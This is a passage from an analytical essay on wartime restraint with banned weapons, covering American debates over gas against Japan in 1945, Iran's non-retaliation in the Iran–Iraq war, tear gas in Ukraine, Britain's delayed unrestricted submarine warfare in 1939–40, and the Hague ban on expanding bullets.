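On 8 June 1943 Roosevelt again threatened full retaliation for any gas attack on an ally. He added a promise that the United States would under no circumstances use such weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies", which was in effect the usual reservation to the Geneva Protocol. He said that general opinion among civilised mankind had outlawed them.

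Read literally, the promise allowed the United States to use gas against Japan, because Japan had used gas first and the United States knew it. Any official who wanted to use gas in 1945 could have made this argument. Yet officials generally treated the promise as if Japan had not yet broken the rule.

### From Iwo Jima to the surrender

Some American officers had long wanted to use gas. After about a thousand marines died taking the small atoll of Tarawa in November 1943, General William Porter, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, argued that gas could shorten the Pacific war and save American lives. His service had resisted restrictions before. Moon recounts how its chief in the 1920s, Amos Fries, who thought disarmament was a communist plot, joined with chemists, veterans' groups and friends in Congress to stop the Senate from ratifying the Protocol. But successive presidents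 disliked gas, and the army gave the service little money.

The case for using gas was about as strong at Iwo Jima as anywhere in the war. Some 20,000 Japanese soldiers held the island from tunnels and bunkers, and Japan had already evacuated the civilians. Planners proposed drenching the island with gas before the landing in February 1945. Stanley Lovell, who directed research for the American wartime intelligence service, claimed in his memoirs that the plan had military approval when it reached Roosevelt, who refused it. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander in the Pacific, reportedly said instead that he himself had decided the United States should not be the first to violate the Geneva Convention. Nearly 7,000 Americans died on the island, and Nimitz is said to have added that many good marines died as a result of the decision.

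The two stories differ on who said no, and both are recollections. Nimitz's is more revealing if he really gave that reason, because the treaty he seems to have had in mind did not legally bind his country, yet he felt obliged to follow it.

Proposals to use gas on Okinawa, where the Americans landed on 1 April, also failed. Conditions then changed quickly. Roosevelt, who had staunchly opposed gas, died on 12 April. Price argues that his death weakened American restraint, as did racist propaganda, which had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to much of the American public. Germany surrendered on 8 May, which ended the danger of German gas attacks on Britain. American planners also thought it unlikely that Japan would start using gas against them.

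On 29 May, while fighting continued on Okinawa, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that American forces make limited use of gas against the last pockets of resistance on outlying islands. According to notes taken by Stimson's assistant, John McCloy, Marshall said it need not be the newest or most powerful gas. Mustard might do, enough to "drench them and sicken them" while American troops kept their distance. He thought gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and believed the government could deal with public opinion. He had already asked his staff to find out where the stocks were and how long it would take to bring them into action.

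Marshall compared gas with other weapons by its effects and treated the public's revulsion as a problem to manage, which is the kind of thinking a taboo is supposed to prevent. He also partly avoided the taboo's worst associations by proposing an ordinary gas and excluding civilians.

In June, officers of the Chemical Warfare Service studied gas attacks in support of the planned invasion of Japan, including attacks on cities that they thought might kill five million people. The army also tested ways of attacking caves, including with gas, at a proving ground in Utah. The study and the tests show that planning for gas, once unthinkable, had become routine staff work, though neither amounted to a decision to use it.

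In June, Marshall's staff argued for a change of policy to the other service chiefs. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Roosevelt and then to President Truman, objected. He cited Roosevelt's 1943 promise, which he thought settled the matter, but he did not try to stop Marshall from going to Truman. Leahy had strong moral views on such weapons, and in his memoirs he recalled telling Roosevelt that germ warfare would violate every Christian ethic he knew of.

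Truman left the policy as it was. He is not known to have ordered the use of gas or to have formally ruled it out. On 18 June he approved the invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, for 1 November. He told his advisers he hoped to avoid "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other". In August the United States dropped two atomic bombs, the Soviet Union entered the war, and Japan surrendered before the invasion began.

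### Moon, Dolan and the unfinished test

Moon attributes this outcome to a moral stigma that gas carried and other weapons did not, and that persisted after the practical dangers had gone. Much of the record supports him. A proposal to use gas had to go up to the president, while commanders used flamethrowers on their own authority. Leahy answered Marshall that the United States had said it would not do such a thing. He did not argue that gas would fail, nor did he use Japan's earlier gas attacks on China as an excuse.

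Dolan starts from the psychology of sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or convenience. He distinguishes taboo trade-offs from tragic ones. In a taboo trade-off, a sacred value conflicts with an ordinary one, and merely considering the exchange feels shameful. Most people, for example, would refuse to discuss a price for selling a child. In a tragic trade-off, two sacred values conflict and people cannot keep both, so they deliberate, painfully, and may give up either one.

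This predicts that leaders will dismiss gas while it offers only speed or savings, and start to consider it seriously once it seems to be the way to save something they value as much as the taboo. In 1945 that was the lives of American soldiers. The battles of Iwo Jima and Okinawa turned a question of military efficiency into one of how many young men the government was willing to lose to keep a rule. On Dolan's account, Marshall still believed in the taboo but now had to weigh it against soldiers' lives.

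The two readings agree about what happened up to May 1945 but disagree about where events were heading. Moon's suggests that the refusal to use gas would probably have held, while Dolan's suggests that it was weakening and that heavy losses on Kyushu might have ended it. The war ended before either prediction could be tested. As with Britain in the summer of 1915, an observer cannot tell whether the refusal would have lasted or the country was still moving toward using gas.

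Both readings also have to compete with explanations that have nothing to do with morality:

- **Logistics.** Much American gas was a long way from the Pacific front, and ships were scarce. Marshall had to ask where the stocks were. This could explain why no gas fell on Okinawa in June, but it does less to explain Iwo Jima, where the Americans had months to prepare and wanted a single bombardment of a small island. And the stocks were far away partly because the policy forbade using them first. Price finds the same thing in Germany, where legal restraints helped to keep gas low on the list for money and materials. Stigma can do its work years in advance and then look like a transport problem.
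- **Coalition policy.** Until May 1945 the danger to Britain was a sufficient reason for restraint. Afterwards the alliance still mattered, because Japan could have retaliated against Chinese troops and civilians with few masks. But Japan was already gassing the Chinese when it saw fit, and concern for them had not produced the retaliation that Roosevelt had promised. As an explanation of June and July, the coalition is much weaker than it is for 1942 to 1944.
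- **The war's early end.** This is the most serious objection to any confident account. The invasion was more than four months away when Truman approved it. He did not need to decide about gas in June, and by mid-August the question had gone.

Dolan's account fits this evidence somewhat better. Stigma kept gas out of use through a series of terrible battles, including Iwo Jima, where the government would have used it if soldiers' lives had simply outweighed the taboo. But losses on that scale led Marshall, the army's leader, to propose using gas. His proposal is hard to explain if the moral status of gas was decisive on its own, since he was the most respected soldier in the country, not an enthusiast from the chemical branch. We can only guess how much further the restraint would have weakened.

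The atomic bomb makes it harder to praise the taboo against gas. The bomb helped to spare the United States a decision about using gas, but it killed far more people than a gas attack on Iwo Jima could have, and in August 1945 it carried no comparable stigma.

### What American soldiers thought

In 1944, the US Army asked enlisted men in Hawaii for their opinions about gas. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses the declassified survey, whose sample was representative of the enlisted soldiers there. The study treats these men as a hard test for the taboo because they were at war with an enemy that had used chemical weapons, and many of them could expect to fight it.

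Up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan, counting both the about 24% who favoured using them first and the 67% who favoured using them only in retaliation. The larger group held roughly the position that Roosevelt had announced the year before.

These figures are evidence against the claim that ordinary soldiers found gas unthinkable under all circumstances, since all but about one in eleven supported using it in some form. But the norm against using gas first had more support. Almost three times as many men wanted to wait for the enemy to use gas as wanted to use it first, even though going first might have spared them some of the fighting. Respondents may also have differed on whether Japan's attacks in China already counted as first use, so some who chose "retaliation" may have meant that gas should be used immediately.

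The study also compares men who had been exposed to tear gas in an army training exercise, which recruits still undergo, with men who had not. Those who had breathed the gas were less willing to see chemical weapons used, even though training is supposed to make a weapon familiar and teach soldiers that they can survive it. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the two groups could have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that stigma can come from physical experience as well as from what people have read or heard, and that an army may strengthen it without intending to.

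Marshall, Leahy and Truman made the decision, and the men surveyed had no vote in it. The survey still limits how much of the non-use of gas can be credited to pressure from below, because the army's enlisted men would probably have supported a president who retaliated with gas in 1944.

### Iran under Iraqi gas attack

Unlike the United States in 1945, a strong state whose population was safe, Iran in the 1980s was weak and its people were exposed to attack. Iraq, which had invaded in 1980, used mustard gas and later nerve agents on Iranian troops, and it also attacked the Iranian town of Sardasht. By the end of the war in 1988, it had caused some 50,000 Iranian chemical casualties, according to Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*. Iraq had broken the ban against Iran itself, on a scale that no country had suffered since 1918, and Iran knew of it from its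 own hospitals.

Iran began a chemical weapons programme in 1983 in response to Iraq's use of gas, but Iddon finds no concrete evidence that it ever retaliated in kind. Late in the war Iraq invited UN experts to examine people it presented as victims of Iranian gas. Credible sources concluded that Iraq's own careless use of gas had probably injured them.

People who credit Iran with principled restraint usually point to Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's supreme leader, who reportedly objected to chemical weapons on religious grounds. If that is right, Iran is an extreme example of stigma, because its leader's view of himself and his state outweighed a direct military need. But the argument depends on whether Iran could have used chemical weapons, and when.

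How much restraint Iran showed depends on what chemical weapons it had and when, which is disputed. In 1998 Iran's delegate told the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that his country had developed a chemical capability only in the last phase of the war, as a deterrent, and had abandoned it after the ceasefire. American officials have long suspected that Iran did more. They accuse it of having made mustard-filled munitions and of sending some to Libya in 1987, and they say its declarations are incomplete. If the capability came late and remained small, Iran spent most of the war without a weapon, like Ethiopia, and only the last year or so can count as restraint. But if Iran had usable munitions by 1987, it showed real restraint by leaving them unused while Iraq was gassing its soldiers.

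Even then, stigma would not be the only possible explanation. Iddon himself reads the war as a failure of deterrence, in which Iraq used gas because Iran could not retaliate effectively. Iraq had much more gas, and by 1988 it was firing missiles at Tehran, which Iranians feared would soon carry chemicals. Iran still had reason to fear for its capital, so its situation was closer to the third column of the table in the first section than to the fourth. Iran was also asking the UN to condemn Iraq, and using gas even once would have ruined its complaint.

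A leader's conscience may well have kept Iran from using gas despite a direct military need for it, but the surviving evidence is not enough to separate the effect of conscience from that of weakness and fear.

### Tear gas and toxic chemicals in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tests whether the stigma against gas extends to riot-control agents, a less clear-cut case. Agents such as CS, a common tear gas, irritate the eyes, skin and lungs, but the effects normally pass. Police forces use them in much of the world. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which Russia and Ukraine both belong, allows this but forbids their use "as a method of warfare".

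Ukraine describes how an irritant can be used as part of a lethal attack. In a video that a Russian unit posted in January 2025, a drone drops what looks like a gas grenade on a shelter, the Ukrainian soldiers leave to escape the smoke, and a second drone attacks them with an explosive. In its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, cites the video as evidence and adds that gas has also killed soldiers directly in closed dugouts.

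Reported attacks have increased quickly. Ukraine counted 9,905 between February 2023 and June 2025, and 2,591 soldiers sought medical care after them. By November 2026 its count had reached about 14,000, with 3,000 cases that needed medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). These figures come from one side in the war, and in mid-2025 Ukrainian prosecutors had verified only 72 of more than 6,000 possible instances.

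Outside confirmation has come slowly. In 2024 the OPCW still called both sides' allegations "insufficiently substantiated", according to *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict* (Crowley, Dando and Jordt, 2024). That November, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, testing separately, had found CS in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian trench. A second report found CS in grenades from three more incidents, but the OPCW did not say which side had used it (The Moscow Times, 2025). The Ukrainian investigation published on 17 November 2026, which covers a single attack in September 2024, was the first to link the gas to the Russian military. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the OPCW found the investigation's methodology met its own technical standards.

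A more serious accusation concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war* reports that the United States accused Russia in May 2024 of using it on Ukrainian troops, probably to drive them out of fortified positions. The Kremlin called the charge baseless. The laboratory findings on CS, a different substance, do not settle it.

Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of the same conduct. Its envoy to the OPCW dismissed the November report as based on a fabricated post on a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. He has also alleged that Ukraine uses and produces toxic chemicals, and Russia has asked the OPCW to send experts to investigate, according to *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.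 Moscow expects that visit in 2027, according to Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*. No OPCW finding has so far supported the Russian charges.

Ukraine says its forces have no riot-control agents in service and have used none in the war. If this is true, Ukraine may be the clearest case in the history of chemical weapons of a country keeping to the ban after its enemy broke it. It has known of the attacks on its soldiers since at least early 2023, and its own evidence suggests that the tactic works. It could have acquired the means to do the same in weeks, since tear gas is cheap and Ukraine already drops grenades from drones. However, Ukraine's word is weak proof, and a few unauthorised grenades could easily escape notice along such a long front.

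Ukraine would have several reasons not to use tear gas itself. The ban that binds it is unconditional, so it forbids use even in retaliation. Russia could also respond with something worse. The damage to Ukraine's standing would be unusually concrete, too. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that 34 countries and the EU called on 25 November 2026 for an end to the use of these agents in Ukraine. Several of those countries, including Britain, France and Germany, also arm Ukraine. These reasons would apply even if the Ukrainian government felt no revulsion at tear gas.

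If the Ukrainian findings are right, stigma has not stopped Russia from using gas, but it may have affected what Moscow will admit. In Vietnam the United States used riot-control agents openly and, as Price notes, maintained that this was not chemical warfare. Russia has not tried that defence, which the convention now rules out. A government could in principle announce that it no longer accepts the convention, but Moscow instead says that the grenades were not its own.

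## Military habit: Britain's delayed answer to German submarine warfare

By the end of October 1939, German submarines were sinking British merchant ships without warning. Until April 1940, British submarines still had orders to stop a German merchant ship, search it and ensure its crew's safety before sinking it. Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, argues that the Royal Navy held back because using submarines against merchant ships was not how it expected to fight. Fear of retaliation explains little of this restraint, because Germany was already attacking without warning.

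### How habit restrains a navy

An armed service's organisational culture is its settled beliefs about the right way to fight, which shape what it buys, trains for and recommends. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) takes the idea from business research, where scholars wanted to know why Japanese companies did so much better than Western ones with similar formal structures.

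A military service's culture can keep a weapon out of use even when nobody fears it or feels ashamed of it. Officers who share the service's beliefs win promotion, and they give money and training time to the weapons they favour. Those weapons improve, while the neglected ones look impractical because nobody has worked on them. In wartime, political leaders depend on the service's expertise, but the service has no plan for using the neglected weapon. If the enemy then breaks a ban on that weapon, Legro expects the service to play the incident down, treat it as an accident whatever the evidence, and argue against doing the same. He expects a service whose culture favours the weapon to treat the same incident as a reason to use it.

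Legro finds both reactions in the air war. British bombers hit Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and the government approved a bombing campaign against Germany four days later. Germany did not retaliate in kind. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly or that the Royal Air Force had attacked on its own. The German air force saw its main job as supporting the army and was busy doing that in France. The British air force, by contrast, believed in bombing the enemy's homeland. When German aircraft accidentally bombed London that August, Britain sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin the next day. Legro concedes that Hitler's hope of making peace with Britain partly explains the difference.

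### Eight cases from the Second World War

In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Legro tested this explanation against the idea that restraint depends on how strong the rule is. He examined three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrict between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. He scored the rule on each for specificity (how clearly it separates what it allows from what it forbids), durability (how long it has been in force and how well it has withstood violations) and concordance (how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy).

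The submarine rule scored highest. It forbade submarines to sink a merchant or passenger ship without providing for the safety of the people on board. It entered international law in 1930, and the major powers, including Britain and Germany, reaffirmed it in the London Protocol of 1936. The gas rule came second, and the bombing rules scored lowest because governments had never concluded a treaty on them.

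Legro assessed each military service's culture using evidence such as war plans, exercises, internal correspondence and memoirs. He judged whether the forbidden method suited the way the service preferred to fight, and if it did, he predicted that the state would break the rule.

| Case | Prediction from the rule's strength | Prediction from culture | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Britain | Restraint | Restraint | Held back until April 1940 |
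| Submarines, Germany | Restraint | Use | Broke the rule within weeks |
| Submarines, United States | Restraint | Restraint | Broke the rule on its first day at war |
| Bombing, Britain | Use | Use | Escalated |
| Bombing, Germany | Use | Restraint | Held back at first against Britain |
| Gas, Britain | Mixed | Restraint | Held back |
| Gas, Germany | Mixed | Restraint | Held back |
| Gas, Soviet Union | Mixed | Restraint | Held back |

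The explanation based on culture correctly predicted seven of the eight cases. The one based on the strength of the rules scored three and a half, counting half a point for each gas case, where it gave no firm prediction. Both failed on American submarines. Tossing a coin would score four on average.

Legro's strongest evidence is the contrast between Britain and Germany at sea, because the same rule applied to both. Hitler had even ordered his captains to obey it, since unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the previous war. But German submariners had trained to attack merchant shipping. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 sank the British liner Athenia, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain said he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser, though the evening was clear and he was close enough to see her outline. Legro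 considers this a mistake that the captain's training made likely.

He says the same of the British submarine Triton, which sank another British submarine, Oxley, a week later. In his view, each crew mistakenly sank the kind of vessel it had trained to attack. Two accidents are weak evidence for this. In *The Phoney War*, the British admiral and submarine historian Sir Arthur Hezlet gives a simpler account of the second, in which both boats were badly out of position and Oxley's reply to Triton's signal was garbled.

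### The British submarine war to March 1940

Britain had wanted to abolish submarines. *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* records that its delegate to the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Lord Lee, called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy". The United States and France objected, so Britain worked to restrict what submarines could do to merchant ships, and its navy planned on the assumption that the restrictions would apply. According to Hezlet, in *The Pre-war British Submarine Fleet*, crews practised firing full salvoes of torpedoes at warships but had not studied the smaller salvoes that suit merchant ships. In 1937 the Admiralty proposed halving its torpedo reserve, reasoning that Germany had fired most of its torpedoes in the First World War at merchant ships, which the law now forbade. In the plans for 1939, the main job of submarines in the North Sea was to report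 German warships leaving port.

Britain put guns on its merchant ships after the sinking of the Athenia, which it called deliberate. On 2 October, German radio called this arming "a direct violation of international law", according to *Legal Rights in the War at Sea* (1939). Legro agrees that some British defensive measures violated the spirit of the London Protocol, and German submariners cited these measures when they asked for restrictions on them to be lifted. On 17 October Germany ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

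Britain could have responded in the same way. The law of the time accepted belligerent reprisals much more readily than today's does. British submarines were already on patrol with torpedoes that could sink a merchant ship as easily as a cruiser, and they needed only an order to do so. But the government kept them to the stop-and-search rules for almost six more months.

The restriction sometimes led to odd results. In September two submarines were ordered to attack the warships escorting a German convoy but leave the merchant ships alone, since nobody could stop and search them with the escort present. On 12 December the submarine Salmon saw the German liner Bremen pass 2,000 yards away, surfaced and signalled her to stop. Bremen kept going, and Salmon had to dive when a German flying boat appeared. Salmon's captain wrote in his patrol report, which Legro quotes, that the navy had told submarine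 commanders at the start of the war to keep strictly to the law. Timidity does not explain his restraint, since the next day he torpedoed two German cruisers without warning, as the rules allowed.

How much Britain gave up by holding back is less certain. Its surface ships had already driven much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas. The most valuable target left was Swedish iron ore, which made up about 40 per cent of Germany's ore imports and was shipped down the Norwegian coast in winter. Most of the ore ships stayed in neutral waters, where British submarines could not lawfully attack them under any orders, but in February and March ice forced some of them into the open sea. Hezlet counts 211 British submarine patrols up to the end of March, and they sank one ore ship. Submarines allowed to sink ships on sight would probably have sunk several more, but they would not have stopped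 the trade.

The British case meets the definition of surviving restraint more fully than almost any of the gas cases, because Britain knew of the defection, was itself the victim, and had submarines at sea. Britain had little further retaliation to fear, but restraint could still hold because the gain from sinking merchant ships on sight was modest and the navy was in no hurry to ask for permission to do so.

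### The hope of German restraint, and neutral opinion

The government's reason for holding back at first was closer to reciprocity than to habit. Hezlet writes that even after the Athenia it hoped Germany would respect the law, and refused to let British submarines break it. By the time Bremen escaped in December, little of that hope remained. The escape exasperated the British press and public, so opinion at home was not an obstacle to changing the policy either.

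Concern for neutral opinion is the most serious alternative to habit as an explanation for Britain's restraint over the next four months. Britain needed American supplies and Scandinavian goodwill, and the waters where its submarines looked for German ships were full of Norwegian, Danish and Swedish ones. A captain who fired without surfacing first might easily hit a neutral ship. Restraint also made good publicity. In March 1940 British submarines stopped two German ships, let the crews take to their boats, and then sank the ships. The Spectator (1940) called this "a typical contrast between British and German sea-warfare", since German submarines had just attacked seven Danish and Norwegian ships without warning.

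The submarine command thought about these sinkings in similar terms. The captains had slightly exceeded their instructions by leaving crews in lifeboats, which Britain did not regard as a safe place. Their admiral, Max Horton, let it pass because he thought international repercussions were unlikely if the crews survived and the sinkings were outside territorial waters.

Germany also worried about the neutrals, but it tried to hide what it was doing. An order signed by General Alfred Jodl (1939), in *Conduct of U-boat warfare on Merchant shipping against England*, allowed submarines to attack any ship in the Bristol Channel without warning, as long as the sinking could pass for a mine explosion.

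But Britain was prepared to offend the neutrals in other ways. It planned to lay magnetic mines off the Swedish ore port of Luleå, partly because so much of the ore travelled in Swedish ships, and dropped the plan only when Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in March. On 8 April it laid mines in Norwegian waters, knowing that this violated Norway's neutrality. Respect for neutral opinion was therefore not its only reason for not torpedoing German freighters. Ministers were probably reluctant to change the orders because of neutral opinion, while the navy probably put so little pressure on them before the spring out of habit.

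### April 1940

On the eve of the German invasion of Norway, Allied submarines were still warning merchant ships before attacking. On 8 April the Polish submarine Orzel, under British command, stopped the German steamer Rio de Janeiro off southern Norway. Orzel's captain gave everyone aboard a quarter of an hour to leave before he sank the ship. The survivors included German soldiers, who admitted they were on their way to Bergen.

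Germany invaded Norway and Denmark the next morning. British submarines were already allowed to attack troop transports without warning, but a transport looked much like any other merchant ship through a periscope. Hezlet, in *The Norwegian Campaign*, reports that Horton and the Admiralty persuaded the government that morning to let submarines sink all German ships on sight in the eastern Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and in waters off the German and Danish coasts. The government had decided by noon. The submarine Sunfish received the order as a German ship was approaching, and sank the ship at five o'clock.

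Sinking ships on sight suddenly offered a greater military gain, because the ships in the Skagerrak now carried an invading army. One convoy that Triton attacked on 10 April carried 8,500 troops. Neutral opinion also mattered less, because Germany had just attacked two of the neutral countries.

These events fit Legro's account only in part. He would expect a service with the Royal Navy's beliefs to resist escalation, but on 9 April its admirals asked for it and had to persuade ministers. The submarine branch had changed since January, when Horton, a celebrated submarine captain of the First World War, took command. He had replaced some twenty older commanding officers with younger men, partly because he doubted that the older men were aggressive enough. The rest of the navy was also learning quickly. On the evening of 9 April, after German aircraft had attacked his ships, the commander of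 the Home Fleet proposed to leave the waters off southern Norway mainly to submarines. Hezlet calls this "a momentous change in the attitude to the submarine".

The old training still affected results. In the first days of unrestricted attacks, British captains repeatedly missed merchant ships because they fired too few torpedoes, having never practised firing more in peacetime.

After making one exception, the government soon made more. Within nine weeks, the navy went from warning German ships to proposing that it sink neutral ones on sight. On 11 April the government extended the zone along the Norwegian coast. By 12 June the Admiralty's *Proposed Instructions for Aircraft and Submarines with Regard to Shipping* (1940) proposed letting submarines attack any ship, at sea or in port, across most of the North Sea, except in Swedish ports. The attached *Instructions for Aircraft and Submarines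 with regard to shipping* exempted neutral ships only if the Admiralty knew their movements in advance and they kept to the agreed route.

### Doubts about the comparison

Eight cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each had reason to expect a gas attack in return if it used gas, so their three decisions are closer to a single case of deterrence than to three separate successes for culture as an explanation. Without them, culture correctly predicts four of the remaining five cases, and the strength of the rules predicts two.

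The scoring also depends on judgement. A researcher who reads a navy's papers already knows what that navy did in the war, and may read into them a culture that fits. War plans are especially hard to interpret. Legro takes the British plans' neglect of attacks on merchant ships as a sign of a battleship-minded culture, but Hezlet shows that the planners were also obeying the law. If a rule shapes what a service trains for, the rule explains some of the restraint that Legro credits to culture. Legro can reply that Germany accepted the same rule and trained its submariners to attack trade anyway.

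His discussion of gas leaves out the war against Japan, though gas was the one area where a defection had definitely occurred. Including that war would support his argument in part, because American neglect of gas before the war fits the American decision not to use it. But it would also weaken his argument, because many Japanese commanders in China disliked gas at first too, and its use was routine within a year.

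The American submarine campaign is the case that most weakens the argument from military habit. The US Navy also thought in terms of battleships, and Legro notes that it neglected the submarine despite its potential value in a war with Japan. Its belief about the proper use of submarines had lasted through two decades of peace, yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, it ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order was not retaliation in kind, because Japan had not been waging an unrestricted submarine campaign against American shipping. American naval planners had discussed such a campaign earlier that year, after watching Germany and Britain abandon the rule.

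Military habit seems to delay a response to a broken ban by months at most, and it is most effective when the forbidden weapon would add little. It weakens during war as officers learn what works and commanders who cannot adapt lose their posts. The military dislike of gas lasted much longer, but in Europe fear of retaliation also kept armies from using it, so they never had the experience that might have changed their minds. By May 1945, American generals had less to fear from Japan, and the army's own chief of staff proposed using gas.

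## Low marginal utility: expanding bullets

Britain kept to the submarine rules in 1939 partly because it had little to gain by breaking them. A small enough gain might keep a weapon out of use even without fear, shame or habit. Expanding bullets are the obvious example. When the Hague Peace Conference voted to ban them in 1899, only Britain and the United States voted against, and few armies other than Britain's used them in combat. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) quotes the historian Maartje Abbenhuis, who considers the ban an achievement "without great cost" for the other governments.

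### What a weapon adds

An effective weapon can have little marginal utility if permitted weapons do the job almost as well. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary rifle bullet puts 85 of every 100 men it hits out of the fight, and an expanding bullet 90. The expanding bullet's marginal utility is only five men in a hundred. That keeps *G*, the gain from use in the first section's inequality, so low that even mild stigma can outweigh it.

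Two legal scholars have tried to work out from past attempts which weapons governments will agree to restrict. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six relevant characteristics. He divides the first, effectiveness, into the power to win wars and "access", the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot. Armies have kept incendiary weapons, despite the terrible suffering they cause, because burning fuel gets inside fortifications. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. She finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and offered a capability that nothing else did at the time. Her fourth factor, whether an army can reach the same objective by other means, is close to marginal utility.

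The table combines the two lists and applies them to the expanding bullet.

| What matters | Whose list | Expanding bullets in 1899 |
|---|---|---|
| Military effectiveness | Both | High in Britain's colonial wars, doubtful elsewhere |
| Other means to the same end | Crootof | Ordinary bullets, or larger ones |
| Novelty | Watts | A new design with an old effect |
| How widely armies have deployed it | Watts | Mainly Britain |
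| Whether ordinary medicine can treat the wounds | Watts | Yes, with difficulty |
| Unnecessary suffering | Crootof | Alleged, and disputed |
| Inability to aim it or control its effects | Crootof | No |
| Disruption of the military or social order | Watts | Little |
| A clear and narrow ban | Crootof | Yes |
| Earlier regulation | Crootof | Yes, an 1868 ban on small explosive bullets |
| Notoriety and public concern | Both | High |
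| Commitment of the states that matter | Crootof | Most, but not the main user |

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that Watts and Crootof both regard a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Watts does say it may be, but Crootof declines to weigh her factors against each other and calls states' commitment the best indicator of a ban's success. She also points out that gas has proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on it is among the more effective.

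### How the bullets wound

A full metal jacket is a hard casing that covers a bullet's nose and keeps the bullet in shape. A fully jacketed rifle bullet travels point first through the body for some distance before it turns sideways, so it may exit before doing much damage. An expanding bullet has an exposed soft or hollow tip that flattens on impact, which widens the bullet and makes it release its energy early in the wound. Chas quotes the surgeon Cuthbert Wallace's 1901 description of such wounds. The entry hole looked ordinary, but a finger pushed into it often found a larger, ragged cavity with the ends of broken bone sticking into it.

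A jacketed bullet is usually enough for a soldier's needs. The 1868 declaration against explosive bullets stated that the aim in war is to disable enemy soldiers. A man shot through the chest or thigh seldom fights on for long, and at several hundred metres it hardly matters whether he drops at once or half a minute later. At the Hague, the Dutch general den Beer Poortugael argued that small-calibre rifles could stop an attack without expanding bullets.

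The difficulty comes at close range, when a wounded man can still reach the person who shot him.

### Dum Dum and the Hague

Expanding bullets were not new. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, armies fired soft lead bullets, which tended to deform and spread when they hit (Finabel 2026). Later rifles fired bullets at higher speeds, so the bullet needed a hard jacket to keep its shape in the barrel. British troops on India's north-western frontier complained that their new .303 rifle, unlike the larger-bore one it replaced, did not stop a charging man. An ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Kolkata, made an expanding version of the bullet, and Woolwich and other factories in the empire produced the Marks III, IV and V. British forces used expanding bullets on the frontier and, in 1898, in Sudan. Reports of the wounds in Sudan caused a public outcry.

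The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the subject of expanding bullets at the Hague. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the bullets as necessary against "savage races", and a Russian delegate replied that this was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. The scientific evidence was weak. A German professor, Paul von Bruns, had fired bullets into animal carcasses and reported severe wounds, but critics pointed out that he had used soft-nosed Mauser hunting bullets, which differed from the British ones. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that the conference was condemning the British bullet without proof. Britain and the United States also argued that armies would adopt larger calibres to make up for the lost stopping power.

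Watts thinks Britain probably joined in 1907 because the declaration's conditional clause left the bullets available for colonial wars. But according to Chas, Britain had by then dropped all plans to use them in combat. Its military delegates still advised joining only if everyone else did, because they feared meeting an enemy whose bullets had more stopping power. This condition of reciprocity suggests that they thought the bullets had some use.

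The change in British policy is hard to explain by low utility. In 1899 the War Office considered expanding bullets indispensable. Britain gave them up eight years later, though they were still as effective at stopping a charging man, because their reputation had changed. Chas writes that by then a state that called itself civilised could not use them without rebuke, even in a colonial war.

### Accusations in two wars

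The Boer War began in October 1899, less than three months after the conference ended. Britain was not bound by the declaration and already had expanding bullets. George Wyndham, a War Office minister, told Parliament on 11 July 1899 that the Mark IV had been the army's service bullet since February 1898 and that troops in South Africa had been issued with it (Hansard). Britain then went back to an ordinary bullet for the war, and the *Daily Mail* praised the government for it.

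It is uncertain whether either side fired expanding bullets at the other. *Over a century of service*, a history of the .303 bullet, treats British use of the Marks IV and V and Boer use of soft-point ammunition as conjecture. Wallace's descriptions come from this war, so at least one surgeon believed he was seeing wounds from expanding bullets. But another medical writer, Clinton Dent, warned in 1900 that any high-velocity bullet could sometimes have an expanding or "explosive" effect, so a surgeon could not be sure from the wound alone that an expanding bullet had caused it.

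The same confusion arose in 1914. From the first weeks of the First World War, the two sides accused each other of using dum-dum bullets, according to the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*. Rifle bullets had changed again, and the new ones could tumble inside the body. Few people knew how severe the resulting wounds could be, and the encyclopedia *1914-1918-online* reports that people often blamed them on dum-dums. Some soldiers did file down the tips of their bullets or load them backwards. This made the bullets inaccurate, could damage the rifle, and did not reliably cause worse wounds.

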